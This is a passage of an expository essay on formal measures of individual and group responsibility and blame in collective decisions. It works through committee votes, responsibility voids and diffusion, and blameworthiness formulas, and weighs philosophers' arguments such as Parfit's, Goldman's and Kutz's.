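| Group | Risk taken by the group |
|---|---|
| The U voter alone | 1 |
| The U voter and one A voter | 1 |
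| The U voter and two A voters | 1 |
| The U voter and three A voters | 0 |
| The whole committee | 0 |

With two A voters in the group, the remaining two members could both have voted for U, and the U voter's ballot would then have given U a majority. If a third A voter joins the group, U cannot get more than two votes, so the four members have taken no risk together, although one of them took a risk of 1.

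The two-step method's result here depends on the order in which the tree shows the votes, which should make no difference in a secret ballot. If the tree shows the U voter as the first of the four to vote, her vote has a value of 0, because the other three can still make sure that U fails. If it shows her voting after any of them, her vote has a value of 1, because for all she knows that person voted for U. The three A votes have a value of 0 in any order, so the group's degree is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Treating the group's votes as one choice avoids the problem.

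In some everyday cases, it is natural to hold a group less responsible than one of its members. For example, a learner driver speeds towards a crossing, unaware that the instructor has a second brake pedal, and the instructor stops the car in time. The learner is reckless, but together they have the car under control. Similarly, a hospital may be less responsible for a risk than a careless doctor if its checks reliably catch the doctor's mistakes.

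In the committee, by contrast, the three A voters did not set out to stop the U voter and did not know how she would vote. Their group still gets 0, as it would if they had agreed to outvote her. The 0 means only that these four ballots together could not have led to U. It is not credit for coordination by the A voters or an excuse for the U voter, whose own degree is still 1.

A group can also be responsible when none of its members is. In an example that Heitzig and Hiller take from Braham and van Hees, three walkers lift a fallen tree off a jogger, although two would have been enough. None of the walkers can see whether the others are really lifting. Under the strict-causation, guaranteed-likelihood and worst-case measures, no single walker is responsible for freeing the jogger, but each pair is. A group's degree of responsibility can therefore be 1 when every member's is 0, and it can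 also be 0 when a member's is 1. It depends on what the members could have done together, which can't be worked out from their individual degrees.

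## Decision procedures that leave no one, or several people, responsible

When no one is responsible for an outcome under a given measure, this matters more if the outcome is harmful than if it is good, as it was when the three walkers freed the jogger. A responsibility void, which many authors call a responsibility gap, is a harmful outcome for which no individual is responsible under a given measure. In the formal literature, diffusion of responsibility is an outcome for which two or more people are each responsible. (Psychologists use the term for the weaker sense of responsibility that people have in groups.) Some authors want procedures to avoid both, so that each harm has exactly one responsible person.

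Whether a procedure has voids depends on the measure. In a secret ballot, the committee can pass U in 16 ways:

| Result | Ways | Strict notion | But-for test | NESS test or risk measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 10 | void | 3 responsible | 3 responsible |
| 4–1 | 5 | void | void | 4 responsible |
| 5–0 | 1 | void | void | 5 responsible |

The strict notion is Baier and colleagues' strategic version of backward responsibility, applied only to individuals. Under this notion, a person is responsible for a harm if at some point she could have been certain of preventing it. No single voter in a secret majority ballot can be certain of preventing a harmful result, so every such result is a responsibility void, an outcome for which no individual is responsible.

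Much of the recent formal work uses the strict notion and traces it to a principle that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated to reject it. Under the principle, a person is responsible for what he did "only if he could have done otherwise". Every U voter could have done otherwise by voting for A, but she could not have guaranteed that A would win. The voids in the third column therefore come from a demanding reading of the principle, and they are a poor reason to excuse anyone. The strict notion is more useful for finding out who had control.

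### Responsible for different things

Braham and van Hees use a weaker standard. Someone is responsible for an outcome if her act was a cause of it by the NESS test and another available act would have been less likely to make her a cause. Every U voter meets this standard. Voids are still possible. Suppose two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and there are two equally likely places. If they choose different ones, neither is responsible for the missed meeting, because neither had a better option.

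Braham and van Hees also ask what exactly each person is responsible for. An outcome has many features, and people may have contributed to different ones. They consider three properties that a procedure might have:

- There is no dictator, meaning a person who can force any of the possible outcomes alone.
- It is complete, so whatever happens, somebody is responsible for each feature of the outcome.
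- It is uniform, so everyone who is responsible for any feature is responsible for the same features.

If a procedure is not uniform, responsibility can be fragmented. In one example, a three-member hiring committee chooses among Ben and Alice, both social choice theorists, and Charlie, an econometrician. If each candidate gets one vote and the chair voted for Ben, Ben gets the job because the chair has the casting vote.

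| Feature of the outcome | Chair | Alice's supporter | Charlie's supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben gets the job | responsible | – | – |
| A social choice theorist gets it | responsible | responsible | – |
| A man gets it | responsible | – | responsible |

Alice's supporter helped keep out the econometrician, and she could have made the appointment of a social choice theorist less likely by voting for Charlie. But she could not have done more to prevent the appointment of a man.

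The theorem states that with three or more possible outcomes, any procedure that is both complete and uniform has a dictator. A procedure that has no dictator and excludes voids must therefore allow fragmentation.

The proof starts from the fact that, in a complete and uniform procedure, anyone responsible for one feature of an outcome is responsible for all of them. A person who does her best for outcome $x$ is not responsible for its failure, so if $x$ fails, she is responsible for nothing. If the smallest group that can force $x$ has several members, one of them could do her best for $y$ while the rest of the group do their best for $x$ and everyone else does their best for $z$. A fourth outcome would leave nobody responsible, so the result is $x$, $y$ or $z$. Braham and van Hees show that whichever of the three parties gets its outcome against the other two could have forced it against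 any opposition.

The result cannot be $z$, because outsiders cannot force $z$ if the group can force $x$. It cannot be $x$ either, because no smaller group can force $x$. It must be $y$, so the lone member can force $y$ by herself. A similar argument shows that she can also force $x$ by herself, which contradicts the assumption that this takes several people. So for each outcome there is an individual who can force it, and it must be the same individual for every outcome, since two people cannot force different outcomes.

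The theorem does not apply to a vote between U and A, because the vote has only two outcomes. If U passes, the only feature to consider is that U passed, and everyone who voted for U is responsible for it. In such a vote, majority rule has no dictator, no voids and no fragmentation.

When there are more options, Braham and van Hees would accept fragmentation rather than dictators or voids, though with some regret. They think members with equal roles should sometimes be equally responsible, and that fragmentation makes it harder to compare people. It can also make voters responsible for outcomes that conflict with their values. In their analysis of the American presidential election of 2000, people in Florida and New Hampshire who voted for Ralph Nader were responsible for George W. Bush's victory and those who voted for Al Gore were not, even though most of the Nader voters were politically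 far from Bush.

These are real drawbacks, but fragmentation still seems the easiest of the three to accept. The hiring table describes what each member did more accurately than a rule that held all three members responsible for everything. The theorem also counts every set of outcomes as a feature, including many that nobody cares about, and it shows only that a void or fragmentation is possible, not how likely either is.

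### The presidential veto

In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao examine diffusion in procedures where people move one at a time and see every earlier move. They apply the strict notion to both good and bad results. Their main example is how the United States makes federal laws, and they treat Congress as a single agent.

| Course of events | Result | Congress | President |
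|---|---|---|---|
| Congress rejects the bill | no law | responsible | – |
| Congress passes it, the president signs | law | responsible | – |
| Congress passes it, the president vetoes, Congress overrides | law | responsible | – |
| Congress passes it, the president vetoes, Congress gives up | no law | responsible | responsible |

Congress is responsible in every row because it can always get either result, by rejecting the bill or by passing it and overriding any veto. The president cannot stop a bill that Congress is determined to pass, and never receives one that Congress rejects. Only the last row is a case of diffusion, because both had a sure way to get the other result. The president could have signed the bill, and Congress could have overridden the veto.

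Treating Congress as one agent hides the fact that overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, while passing a bill normally takes a simple majority. The members who passed the bill may not have had the votes to override the veto, and if they did not, it is misleading to say that they could have made it law.

The Articles of Confederation, which preceded the Constitution, had no presidential veto. Congress decided alone, so there was no diffusion. Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure with two agents can avoid diffusion only by making one of them a dictator, as Congress was. With three or more agents, a procedure that avoids diffusion must be an "elected dictatorship", in which every course of events reaches a point where one person can secure any of the possible decisions, whatever the others do.

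In a hypothetical colony, the assembly can send a bill to the governor or the king. The governor can return it to the assembly for a final decision or pass it on to the king, whose decision is final. Nobody is a dictator at the outset, but the assembly or the king always ends up deciding alone.

To prove the general result, Naumov and Tao first reduce a procedure to the smallest one that gives everyone the same powers at corresponding points, for example by merging successive choices by the same person. Suppose that in the reduced procedure one person can either end the procedure with result $Y$ or let it continue. If it continues, another person eventually makes a final choice and picks $X$. Both are responsible for $X$, because the first could have ended the procedure with $Y$ and the second could have chosen differently. The president's power to sign creates diffusion in this way.

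A procedure without diffusion therefore cannot allow such early exits. Similarly, no choice before the last can rule out a result that another choice would have left open, because the person making it could have prevented that result. Every result must remain available until the final choice, so the person who makes that choice can pick any of them.

With two agents, each course of events leads to a point where one of them can decide everything, so we can treat the procedure as a race to gain that power. In a two-player game of this kind, one player can guarantee a win. That player can secure any decision from the start and is therefore a dictator.

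The converse is false, because a procedure can have a dictator and still allow diffusion. Congress is a dictator in the veto example, since it can always get either result. The paper's introduction says this procedure is not an elected dictatorship, but it is one by the paper's own definition.

Naumov and Tao's other 2025 paper, on responsibility gaps, also lets people act simultaneously at each step. Jiang and Naumov (2025) report its main result in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*. When everyone has full information about earlier steps, the procedures without voids are exactly the elected dictatorships. When information is incomplete, the procedures without voids fall between a narrower and a wider version of the idea, which Naumov and Tao call "epistemic" and "semi-epistemic" elected dictatorships. It follows that if people act in turn with full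 information about earlier steps, a procedure without diffusion has no voids either.

Naumov and Tao's test requires someone to be responsible for good results as well as harms. Suppose two factories on a river each hold 10 kilograms of a pollutant and decide simultaneously whether to dump it. Fifteen kilograms would kill the fish. If both dump, each is responsible, because either could have saved the fish by holding back. If neither dumps, nobody is responsible for the fish's survival on the strict notion, because neither factory alone could have ensured their death. The procedure therefore fails the test, even though someone is responsible for every harm. Jiang and Naumov count only violations of a rule about what is acceptable, which seems better for anyone worried about harm.

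### Acting in turn

Having people act in turn can remove a void. In an example from Jiang and Naumov, a dance team must send a man and a woman in the same colour to an opening ceremony. Ann, Bob and Charles each own a red, a white and a blue costume. They choose independently, turn up in three different colours, and are disqualified. This is a void because none of them could have guaranteed a match.

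If Ann chooses first and the men can see her choice, either man can prevent disqualification by matching her. This removes the responsibility void, but if neither man matches her, both are responsible. If Ann chooses last, she can prevent disqualification by matching one of the men, and she alone is responsible if she does not.

Acting in turn never creates a void where there was none, because anyone who could prevent the harm without seeing other people's choices can still do so. But it may not remove every void. Suppose the committee votes aloud in turn. A member can be certain of stopping U only if two others have already voted for A. Of the 16 ways U can pass, 10 are still voids, 3 have one responsible member, and 3 have two or three, so opening the ballot has replaced some of the voids with diffusion.

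Checking a large procedure is hard because 30 people who each make a yes-or-no choice can produce over a billion combinations. Jiang and Naumov study how the difficulty grows when a formula describes which combinations are acceptable. They place the problems on a standard scale in which each level adds another alternation between "for every" and "there is". Checking for diffusion is at the second level, and checking for voids is at the third. Surprisingly, checking that a procedure has neither is at the second level.

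### Responsibility for a void

Suppose that two factories each hold 20 kilograms of the pollutant, that either factory's supply is enough to kill the fish, and that factory A decides before factory B whether to dump. If A dumps, the fish die whatever B does. Under the strict notion, A is not responsible, because B might have killed them anyway. This is clearly wrong if we want to know who killed the fish.

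*Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* avoids this void by adding its other form of responsibility, for seeing to an outcome. Factory A saw to the fish's death because it could guarantee the death throughout and removed the last chance of avoiding it. With both forms, there are no voids when two agents act in turn with full information. If the agent who removed the last chance of avoiding the harm could guarantee the harm throughout, she saw to it. If at some point she could not, the other agent could have guaranteed its prevention at that point and is responsible on the strict notion.

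With three agents, there can again be outcomes for which no one is responsible. The paper's example is Barry Beach, who was serving a 100-year sentence for murder in Montana and asked for clemency in 2014. The governor could grant it only if a state board recommended it, and the board had made clear that it would not. A bill in the legislature would have let the governor decide alone. If the legislature had rejected the bill and the board had then refused, Beach would have stayed in prison and no one would have been responsible in either sense. The governor would have had no say. The board could not have guaranteed from the start that Beach would stay in prison, because the legislature might have bypassed it. The legislature could not have guaranteed either his release or his continued imprisonment.

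However, the legislature could have prevented the void by passing the bill, which would have made the governor responsible for the decision. The board could also have prevented it by recommending clemency and leaving the decision to the governor. The state's House of Representatives approved the bill in January 2015, and the governor freed Beach that November.

Responsibility for a void is called second-order responsibility. Jiang and Naumov illustrate it in *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) with a conference paper that goes unreviewed. If a reviewer was assigned, the reviewer is responsible. If nobody was assigned, the chair of the programme committee is responsible for the lack of a responsible person. If the chair was ill and had no replacement, there may be a second-order void, for which someone else may be responsible in turn. Jiang and Naumov prove that if $n$ people each act once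 in a fixed order, someone is responsible for any harm at order $n$ or lower.

They present this as an alternative to holding groups responsible. Suppose three factories, each able to kill the fish alone, act in the order A, B, C, and only A holds back. Under the strict notion, no factory is individually responsible, but B and C are responsible as a group. At the second order, B alone is responsible, because if it had held back, any dumping by C would have been C's responsibility.

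The method does not always single out one person. If the five committee members vote aloud in turn and all choose U, nobody is responsible at the first or second order, but members 1, 2 and 3 are all responsible at the third. Their votes passed U, so the result is sensible, but they are also responsible under the NESS test and the risk measure, which rest on a better reason. Their votes were wrong because they helped to pass a harmful proposal, not because they left nobody accountable for it.

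Second-order responsibility makes more sense for the people who design procedures and assign tasks. A chair who assigns no reviewer has done something wrong that is different from failing to write a review.

### When the majority answers against every member

The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that some procedures leave no member responsible and that we must then hold the group itself responsible. His argument uses the discursive dilemma, in which majority votes on separate questions lead to a decision that most or all members oppose. In a version from *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021), a three-member committee decides whether to interview a job candidate. The members vote separately on three criteria, and the committee invites her if a majority finds that she meets the first, a majority the second, and a majority the third.

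| | Good researcher? | Good teacher? | Will do administrative work? | Invite her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Member 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Member 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority on each criterion | yes | yes | yes | **yes** |

Each member thinks the candidate fails one criterion, so none of them would invite her. The committee invites her anyway. If this turns out to be a mistake, Pettit would say no member is responsible for it. Pettit also warned that if nobody could hold groups responsible in such cases, they would be free to commit abuses.

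Each criterion passed by two votes to one, so any member could have prevented the invitation by changing a single "yes" to "no", and all three pass the but-for test. Pettit's void depends on the moral claim that none of them could acceptably use this power, because doing so would have meant giving an untruthful answer.

Braham and van Hees reply that voting strategically is often reasonable. The 2024 article *Against Corporate Responsibility* similarly argues that a group's members control its attitudes through strategic behaviour and are therefore responsible for what it does.

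Duijf and Van De Putte also consider the case where members may vote untruthfully. They hold a member responsible for a decision unless she did as much as possible to avoid it. She did not do as much as possible if another vote would have avoided the decision whenever hers did, and in some further cases too. When untruthful voting is allowed, the best way for a member to avoid an invitation is to answer "no" to every question. If the committee invites the candidate, at least two members must have answered "yes" to at least one question, so at least two are responsible.

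But they also find procedures that have voids even when members may vote untruthfully. Three experts advise a government on a farm policy. The government will adopt the policy if it creates no serious inequality among farmers and either produces a needed food surplus or produces no surplus when none is needed. All three experts say that the policy would create no inequality and would produce a surplus that nobody needs, so the government rejects it. Suppose this was a mistake. An expert who wanted to avoid rejection might have denied that there would be a surplus. But that vote would have led to rejection if the others had thought a surplus was needed and had disagreed about whether there would be one. No other vote was at least as good as the expert's actual vote in every case, so no expert is responsible.

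Duijf and Van De Putte prove that such voids cannot arise if each criterion always counts in the same direction. The farm example doesn't meet this condition, because a surplus counts for the policy if there is a need for it and against the policy if there isn't.

The three experts unanimously gave answers that required rejection, so it is odd to say that they did all they could to avoid it. That verdict depends on each expert knowing nothing about how the others would vote. If an expert had good reason to expect the other two to predict an unneeded surplus, some votes would have been better than others.

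Hindriks (2009), in *Corporate Responsibility and Judgment Aggregation*, objects that arguments like Pettit's neglect how we judge individuals, in particular whether they assessed the relevant reasons badly. Suppose the job candidate is a poor researcher. Members 2 and 3 then misjudged her research, and their votes settled that question. If they did not read her papers, we can blame them for that without expecting anyone to lie.

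This seems a better reply than the appeal to strategic voting. A member who honestly thinks the candidate teaches well has done what the committee asked of her. Even if all three judged carefully, we can still ask why they kept to the procedure. In Duijf and Van De Putte's version, they share their opinions before the committee decides, so they could all see that nobody wanted to invite the candidate. Unless the rules forbade it, any of them could have proposed a direct vote.

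Szigeti, in *Are Individualist Accounts of Collective Responsibility Morally Deficient?*, argues more generally that once we have judged the individuals, no responsibility is left over for the group. That may be right about blame. But a committee can make a harmful mistake even if every member acted reasonably, and the people harmed may still have a claim to compensation from the organisation, which may also have to change the rule. Neither requires us to blame the group as if it were another person.

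### Is diffusion a defect?

Most of these authors consider diffusion undesirable because people who share responsibility may blame each other or leave it to each other to act. Mohsen and Naumov instead look for procedures that make several people responsible for any harm. On the strict notion, diffusion means that several people could each have prevented the outcome, which is a safeguard when the outcome is a harm.

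Suppose that each committee member independently has a 10% chance of mistakenly supporting U.

| Procedure | Chance that U passes | Responsible if it does, on the strict notion |
|---|---|---|
| One member decides | 10% | one |
| Secret majority ballot | 0.9% | nobody |
| U needs all five votes | 0.001% | all five |

If we wanted exactly one responsible person for every harm, we would choose the procedure under which harm is most likely. Requiring all five votes makes harm ten thousand times less likely, and if U passes anyway, nobody has a good excuse, because any member who points out that the other four could have stopped it could have stopped it too.

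Sharing the power might make people less careful, but each of five members with a veto would need a 63% chance of supporting U before the group was as dangerous as a single member with a 10% chance. A more serious problem is that mistakes are often not independent. If all five rely on the same forged safety study, five vetoes may be hardly better than one.

Vetoes also stop good proposals. If each of five members has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good proposal, a rule that requires all five votes will block 41% of good proposals. This is a stronger objection to giving everyone a veto than the fact that several people would be responsible for a harm.

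## What a degree of contribution shows about blame

A member who votes for U because a forged safety study misled her contributes as much to the harm as one who votes for U after reading the real study, but she deserves less blame. To judge how much a member is to blame, we also need to know what she believed and what she would have lost by voting differently.

### Averaging over what the agent believed

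To get a person's degree of blame, Chockler and Halpern average her act's degree of responsibility over the situations she thought possible before acting, weighted by how probable she thought each one was:

$$\text{blame}(a)=\sum_{s}\Pr(s)\,\mathrm{dr}(a,s)$$

Here $a$ is her act, $s$ runs over the situations she thought possible, and $\mathrm{dr}(a,s)$ is the degree of responsibility the act would have for the harm in $s$.

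In one example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, and one of their rifles holds a live bullet, but nobody knows which. All ten shoot, and the prisoner dies. The man with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. But each of the ten thought there was a one in ten chance that he had the live bullet, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

If all ten rifles were loaded, and everyone knew it, each man's degree of blame would again be 1/10, because nine others would have to hold their fire for his shot to be decisive. A degree of 1/10 can therefore mean either a small chance of being the only killer or the certainty of being one of ten. Most people would probably blame the marksmen more in the second case, since each knows he is shooting a man.

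A person can also have full causal responsibility and no blame, or the reverse. If the man with the live bullet was certain that he had a blank, his degree of blame is 0. If another man was certain that he had the live bullet, his degree of blame is 1, even though his rifle held a blank.

This seems too lenient on the first man if he had no good reason for his certainty. Chockler and Halpern also allow us to measure blame relative to the beliefs someone should have had. In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug that kills a patient with high blood pressure. The doctor did not know about this side effect, so his degree of blame is 0 relative to his actual beliefs. A lawyer could argue that he should have known about it, because the medical literature documents it, and that he should have checked the patient's blood pressure. His degree of blame is high relative to the beliefs he would then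 have had.

### Raising the risk, and the cost of avoiding it

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, measure how much an act raised the chance of harm and reduce the result if avoiding the harm would have been costly. Let $P_a$ be the probability of harm if the agent does $a$, and $c(a)$ the expected cost of doing $a$. The blameworthiness of $a$ relative to an alternative $b$ is

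$$\max(0,\;P_a-P_b)\times\frac{N-\max(c(b)-c(a),\,0)}{N}$$

The number $N$ must be larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less the costs count. An act's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value this formula gives for any alternative.

Suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and he did nothing. Bob's inaction raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but his blameworthiness is still close to 0 if we choose an $N$ only slightly above the cost of dying.

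One choice can also carry different degrees of blameworthiness for different harms. In another of their examples, six people will die if a man does not pull a lever. If he pulls it, five will still die, but the sixth will have an 80% chance of surviving. If he does not pull it, his blameworthiness is 0 for the five deaths and, assuming that pulling it has no downside, 0.8 for the sixth.

A committee member who thinks the other four are tossing coins has a blameworthiness of 0.375 for voting for U if she would lose nothing by voting for A. If she would lose a promotion that we value at 20, the figure falls to 0.3 with $N=100$ and to 0.075 with $N=25$. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of $N$ is partly subjective and depends on the situation. The choice matters because the formula ignores how bad the harm is. Unless we choose a larger $N$ when lives are at stake, the prospect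 of losing a promotion reduces the blame for a vote that kills people as much as for one that inconveniences them.

### Blaming a group that could have coordinated

The formula gives an implausible answer when each person correctly expects the others to cause the harm. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of 100 fishermen who share a lake in which all the fish will die if at least ten of the men overfish. Each is almost sure that ten others will, so he overfishes too. We cannot call his belief unreasonable, since it turned out to be right. His own choice hardly changes the probability of losing the fish, so his blameworthiness is almost 0, even though the fishermen together killed all the fish.

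Friedenberg and Halpern therefore ask what a group could have achieved by coordinating. The fishermen might have installed sensors to monitor catches, or lobbied for legal limits. They calculate the group's blameworthiness with the same formula, but the alternatives are now the situations the group could have brought about, and the costs include the cost of organising. The group's blameworthiness is close to 0 if no two fishermen speak the same language, and close to 1 if a short meeting would have solved the problem.

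They then use the Shapley value to divide the whole group's blameworthiness among its members. The economist H. Peyton Young proved that only this division meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the group's total, and they must not depend on what people are called. If a person adds at least as much to every group's blameworthiness in one situation as in another, her share must also be at least as large in the first.

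Their worked example is a committee of seven voting on a good bill that needs four votes. Five members, including Member 1, voted no, and the bill failed. Member 1 believed that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes, and that any group of $n$ members could have raised those chances by $5n$ percentage points through social pressure, at a cost of $100n$. Changing her own vote would have cost a further 2,000.

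With member 1 voting no and nobody applying pressure, the bill had a 54% chance of passing. Pressure from all seven would have raised every other member's chance of voting yes to 95% and the bill's chance of passing to 99.8%, an increase of 0.453. The published results fit $N=5{,}000$, so the cost of 700 reduces this increase by 14%, giving a group blameworthiness of 0.390. The next table shows how the figures change with the member's beliefs or vote.

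| Member's situation | Whole committee | Her share |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Changing her vote would have cost only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Pressure would have added only 3 points per person | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| The others had only a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| She voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

When pressure is less effective, the committee is less blameworthy because it had less power to prevent the harm. Member 1's share rises slightly, though, because her own vote matters more. The last row shows that even a member who voted for the bill has a small share, since she could have pressed her colleagues to do the same. That seems fair if she didn't try to persuade them.

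The philosopher David Cooper argued in 1968 that we cannot always divide a group's blame. In his example, a stew may be delicious because of how its ingredients combine, and it makes no sense to ask how much of the flavour comes from the carrots. Friedenberg and Halpern take this as a rejection of their first condition, that the shares add up to the total. Zimmerman's objection to fixed totals also counts against this condition, since each man's share would fall from 1/100 to 1/1,000 if there were a thousand fishermen instead of a hundred. The group figure is still useful for answering fishermen who say they could do nothing.

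### A voter who trusts a poll

Heitzig and Hiller do not let beliefs about other voters excuse anyone, so their risk measure stays at 1 for anyone who votes for U, even if she has seen a poll. The next table compares this measure with the ones that use beliefs, for a secret ballot in the committee of five where a voter loses nothing by voting for A. The last column gives the chance, based on the voter's own beliefs, that U will pass and her vote will count as a cause under the NESS test.

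| What a U voter believes about each of the other four | Blameworthiness | Chockler and Halpern's blame | Risk | Chance of being a cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% likely to vote for U | 0.375 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 90% likely | 0.05 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.996 |
| 99% likely | 0.0006 | 0.34 | 1 | almost 1 |
| 10% likely | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

A poll that predicts a landslide for U cuts her blameworthiness to about an eighth of what it was, and one that predicts it with more certainty cuts it almost to zero. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame falls much less. It stays above 1/3 however sure she is that the others will vote for U, because her degree of responsibility after a 5 to 0 vote is 1/3.

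The second and last rows have the same blameworthiness because an even split among the other voters is equally unlikely in both. But one voter expects to help pass a harmful proposal, while the other expects it to fail and may be voting for it as a favour to a colleague. Chockler and Halpern's measure assigns much more blame to the voter who expects the proposal to pass, which seems right. Heitzig and Hiller's measure assigns both voters the maximum.

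Heitzig and Hiller are right to reject the poll as an excuse. If all five members trust it and vote for U, each has a blameworthiness of only 0.05 for a result that was nearly certain, so they escape blame as the fishermen do. We can reject the excuse without ignoring the poll. As the last column shows, the surer a member is of a landslide for U, the surer she should be that her vote will be one of its causes. Her belief shows that she was unlikely to change the result and that she knew she was helping to bring it about.

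### Choosing not to know

In Heitzig and Hiller's example about warming and cooling, humanity must choose between high and low greenhouse gas emissions. High emissions cause the harm if the danger is warming, and low emissions cause it if an ice age is coming. Humanity has to guess which danger is real in one version of the example, but can first find out in the other. The next table gives humanity's backward responsibility if it guesses.

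| | No way to find out: right guess | No way to find out: wrong guess | Chose not to find out: right guess | Chose not to find out: wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict causation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negligence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the worst-case measure, the responsibility comes from humanity's refusal to find out. The refusal raises the worst-case probability of harm from 0 to 1, so it has a value of 1 even if humanity then guesses right. Humanity's responsibility is 0 only if it finds out and acts on the answer.

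Heitzig and Hiller do not discuss the negligence measure here, but the last row follows from their formulas. Refusing to find out carries no risk by itself, because humanity could still guess right whichever danger was real. The two guesses then carry the same risk, so neither is negligent. This is a serious fault in the measure, since wilful ignorance is one of the clearest cases of negligence. Treating the refusal and the guess as a single plan corrects the result. The plan carries a risk of 1, while finding out and acting on the answer carries none, so the plan's negligence is 1.

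A committee member may choose not to read the safety study so that she can later say she did not know. Her blameworthiness for U's harm may be 0 relative to what she actually believed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would instead use the beliefs she ought to have had, as they do for a drunk driver who felt sure he could drive safely. If the other members were equally likely to vote either way, her blameworthiness would then be 0.375, the same as that of a member who read the study and voted for U anyway.

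Some philosophers would not treat these two members alike. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, the debate about ignorance has concentrated on blame and the awareness it requires. If blame requires awareness of doing wrong, we can blame the member who did not read the study only for an earlier choice that she knew to be wrong, such as leaving the study in its envelope. That requirement would excuse people too careless to notice their own carelessness. It seems better to ask how easily she could have found out and how much was at stake. An hour's reading is little to ask of her when the proposal might seriously harm people.

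### Luck

Suppose two members of different committees vote for U with the same beliefs. In one committee U passes by 3 to 2, and in the other it fails by 1 to 4. Only the first member has contributed to a harm, but that difference is due entirely to how other people voted. Heitzig and Hiller cite the philosopher Thomas Nagel in support of disregarding such moral luck, so their risk measure is 1 for both members. The blameworthiness formula also gives them the same result, because it uses only what they believed beforehand.

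But information can also be a matter of luck. If one member happens to see the poll predicting a landslide and another misses it, the first has a blameworthiness of 0.05 and the second 0.375 for the same vote. Heitzig and Hiller avoid this, but only by ignoring what people reasonably believed about each other. Luck about polls is harder to accept than luck about results. A member whose committee passed U may owe its victims an apology or compensation, while a member whose committee didn't pass it has no victims. Seeing a poll, however, doesn't reduce what a member owes the victims of U.

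### "My vote made no difference"

After a 5 to 0 vote, any member can defend herself with an argument that has three premises:

1. U would have passed even if I had voted for A.
2. If so, I did not contribute to its passing.
3. I am not to blame in connection with a harm to which I did not contribute.

The first premise is true, but in a secret ballot she learned it only from the count. When she voted, the others might have been evenly split, and she took that risk, so the premise does not excuse her decision. It is a better defence for members 4 and 5 in an open vote, who knew that three colleagues had already voted for U. Whether their defence succeeds depends on the other two premises.

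Alvin Goldman rejects the second premise in *Why Citizens Should Vote* (1999). He compares votes to forces acting on an object. When five people push a car that three could move, each of them helps to move it, even though the other four would have moved it anyway. In the same way, everyone who votes for the winner is a partial cause of the victory. So if the vote is 5 to 0, each member has helped to pass U.

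Goldman offers this as a reason to vote, and that use of it is open to serious objections. If U is going to pass anyway, voting against it protects nobody. A citizen who votes only to avoid being one of the causes seems more concerned with her own record than with the victims. The argument would also give her a reason to vote for a good candidate who is winning by a landslide, even when she could do more good with the hour. These are strong objections to a duty to turn out, but they matter less for a committee member who already has the ballot in front of her, since choosing A takes no more time than choosing U. They also do not count against Goldman's causal claim, and people harmed by U can reasonably say that all five members helped to harm them.

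Derek Parfit rejects the third premise. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argues that an act may be wrong even if it harms nobody by itself, because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. When two people shoot a victim and either shot would have been enough to kill him, Parfit holds that both act wrongly because together they kill him.

Parfit says that the people who together do the harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. This is meant to exclude bystanders. In a 5 to 0 vote there is no single smallest group, because any three members could have defeated U. We could instead say that a member is among those who together do the harm if they belong to at least one of these groups of three. Each member belongs to six of the ten possible groups, so each vote may be wrong on Parfit's view.

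A harder problem is that a group can do wrong together while each member does the right thing. Frank Jackson gives the example of a line of cars moving dangerously fast. The drivers should all slow down, but any driver who slowed down alone would cause a crash. So an act is not wrong merely because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. It also matters whether the person had a better option given what everyone else was doing, and the driver did not. If a U voter knows that U will pass, voting for A instead would have neither better nor worse effects. Parfit's principle explains why her vote for U is wrong only if we already accept that people should not join in a harm when they can stay out of it without giving anything up.

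Christopher Kutz defends something close to that idea in *Complicity* (2000). One of his examples is the 1945 bombing of Dresden by hundreds of aircraft. The firestorm was already burning when many of the crews arrived, so most of them could say that their own bombs made no difference. Kutz holds that a person is accountable for what a group does if she acts with the intention of doing her part in it, whatever difference she makes. Someone who votes for U intends her vote to count towards passing it, so all five members are accountable after a 5 to 0 vote.

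Kutz's account depends heavily on how we describe what the group is doing. A member who votes for A also takes part intentionally in the committee's decision, and may accept beforehand that the majority's decision will bind her. If the joint act is "deciding by majority vote", she is as much a participant as anyone. Kutz can reply that she took part in deciding but not in passing U, which seems the right description. But we choose that description because her vote did not help U, so the account needs some idea of contribution as well as the intention to take part. The account is also harder to apply to the fishermen, who share no project and would each prefer the others to stay at home.

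### Avoiding being a cause

*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees 2012) ties responsibility to causation but does not require that anyone could have changed the outcome. It requires that the person chose autonomously, that her act was a cause of the harm under the NESS test, and that she had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. The 2009 draft of the article tests the last condition by comparing the avoidance potential of the acts open to her. An act's avoidance potential is the number of feasible combinations of the others' acts in which she would not be a cause of the harm. She had such an opportunity if some reasonable act had a higher avoidance potential than the one she chose.

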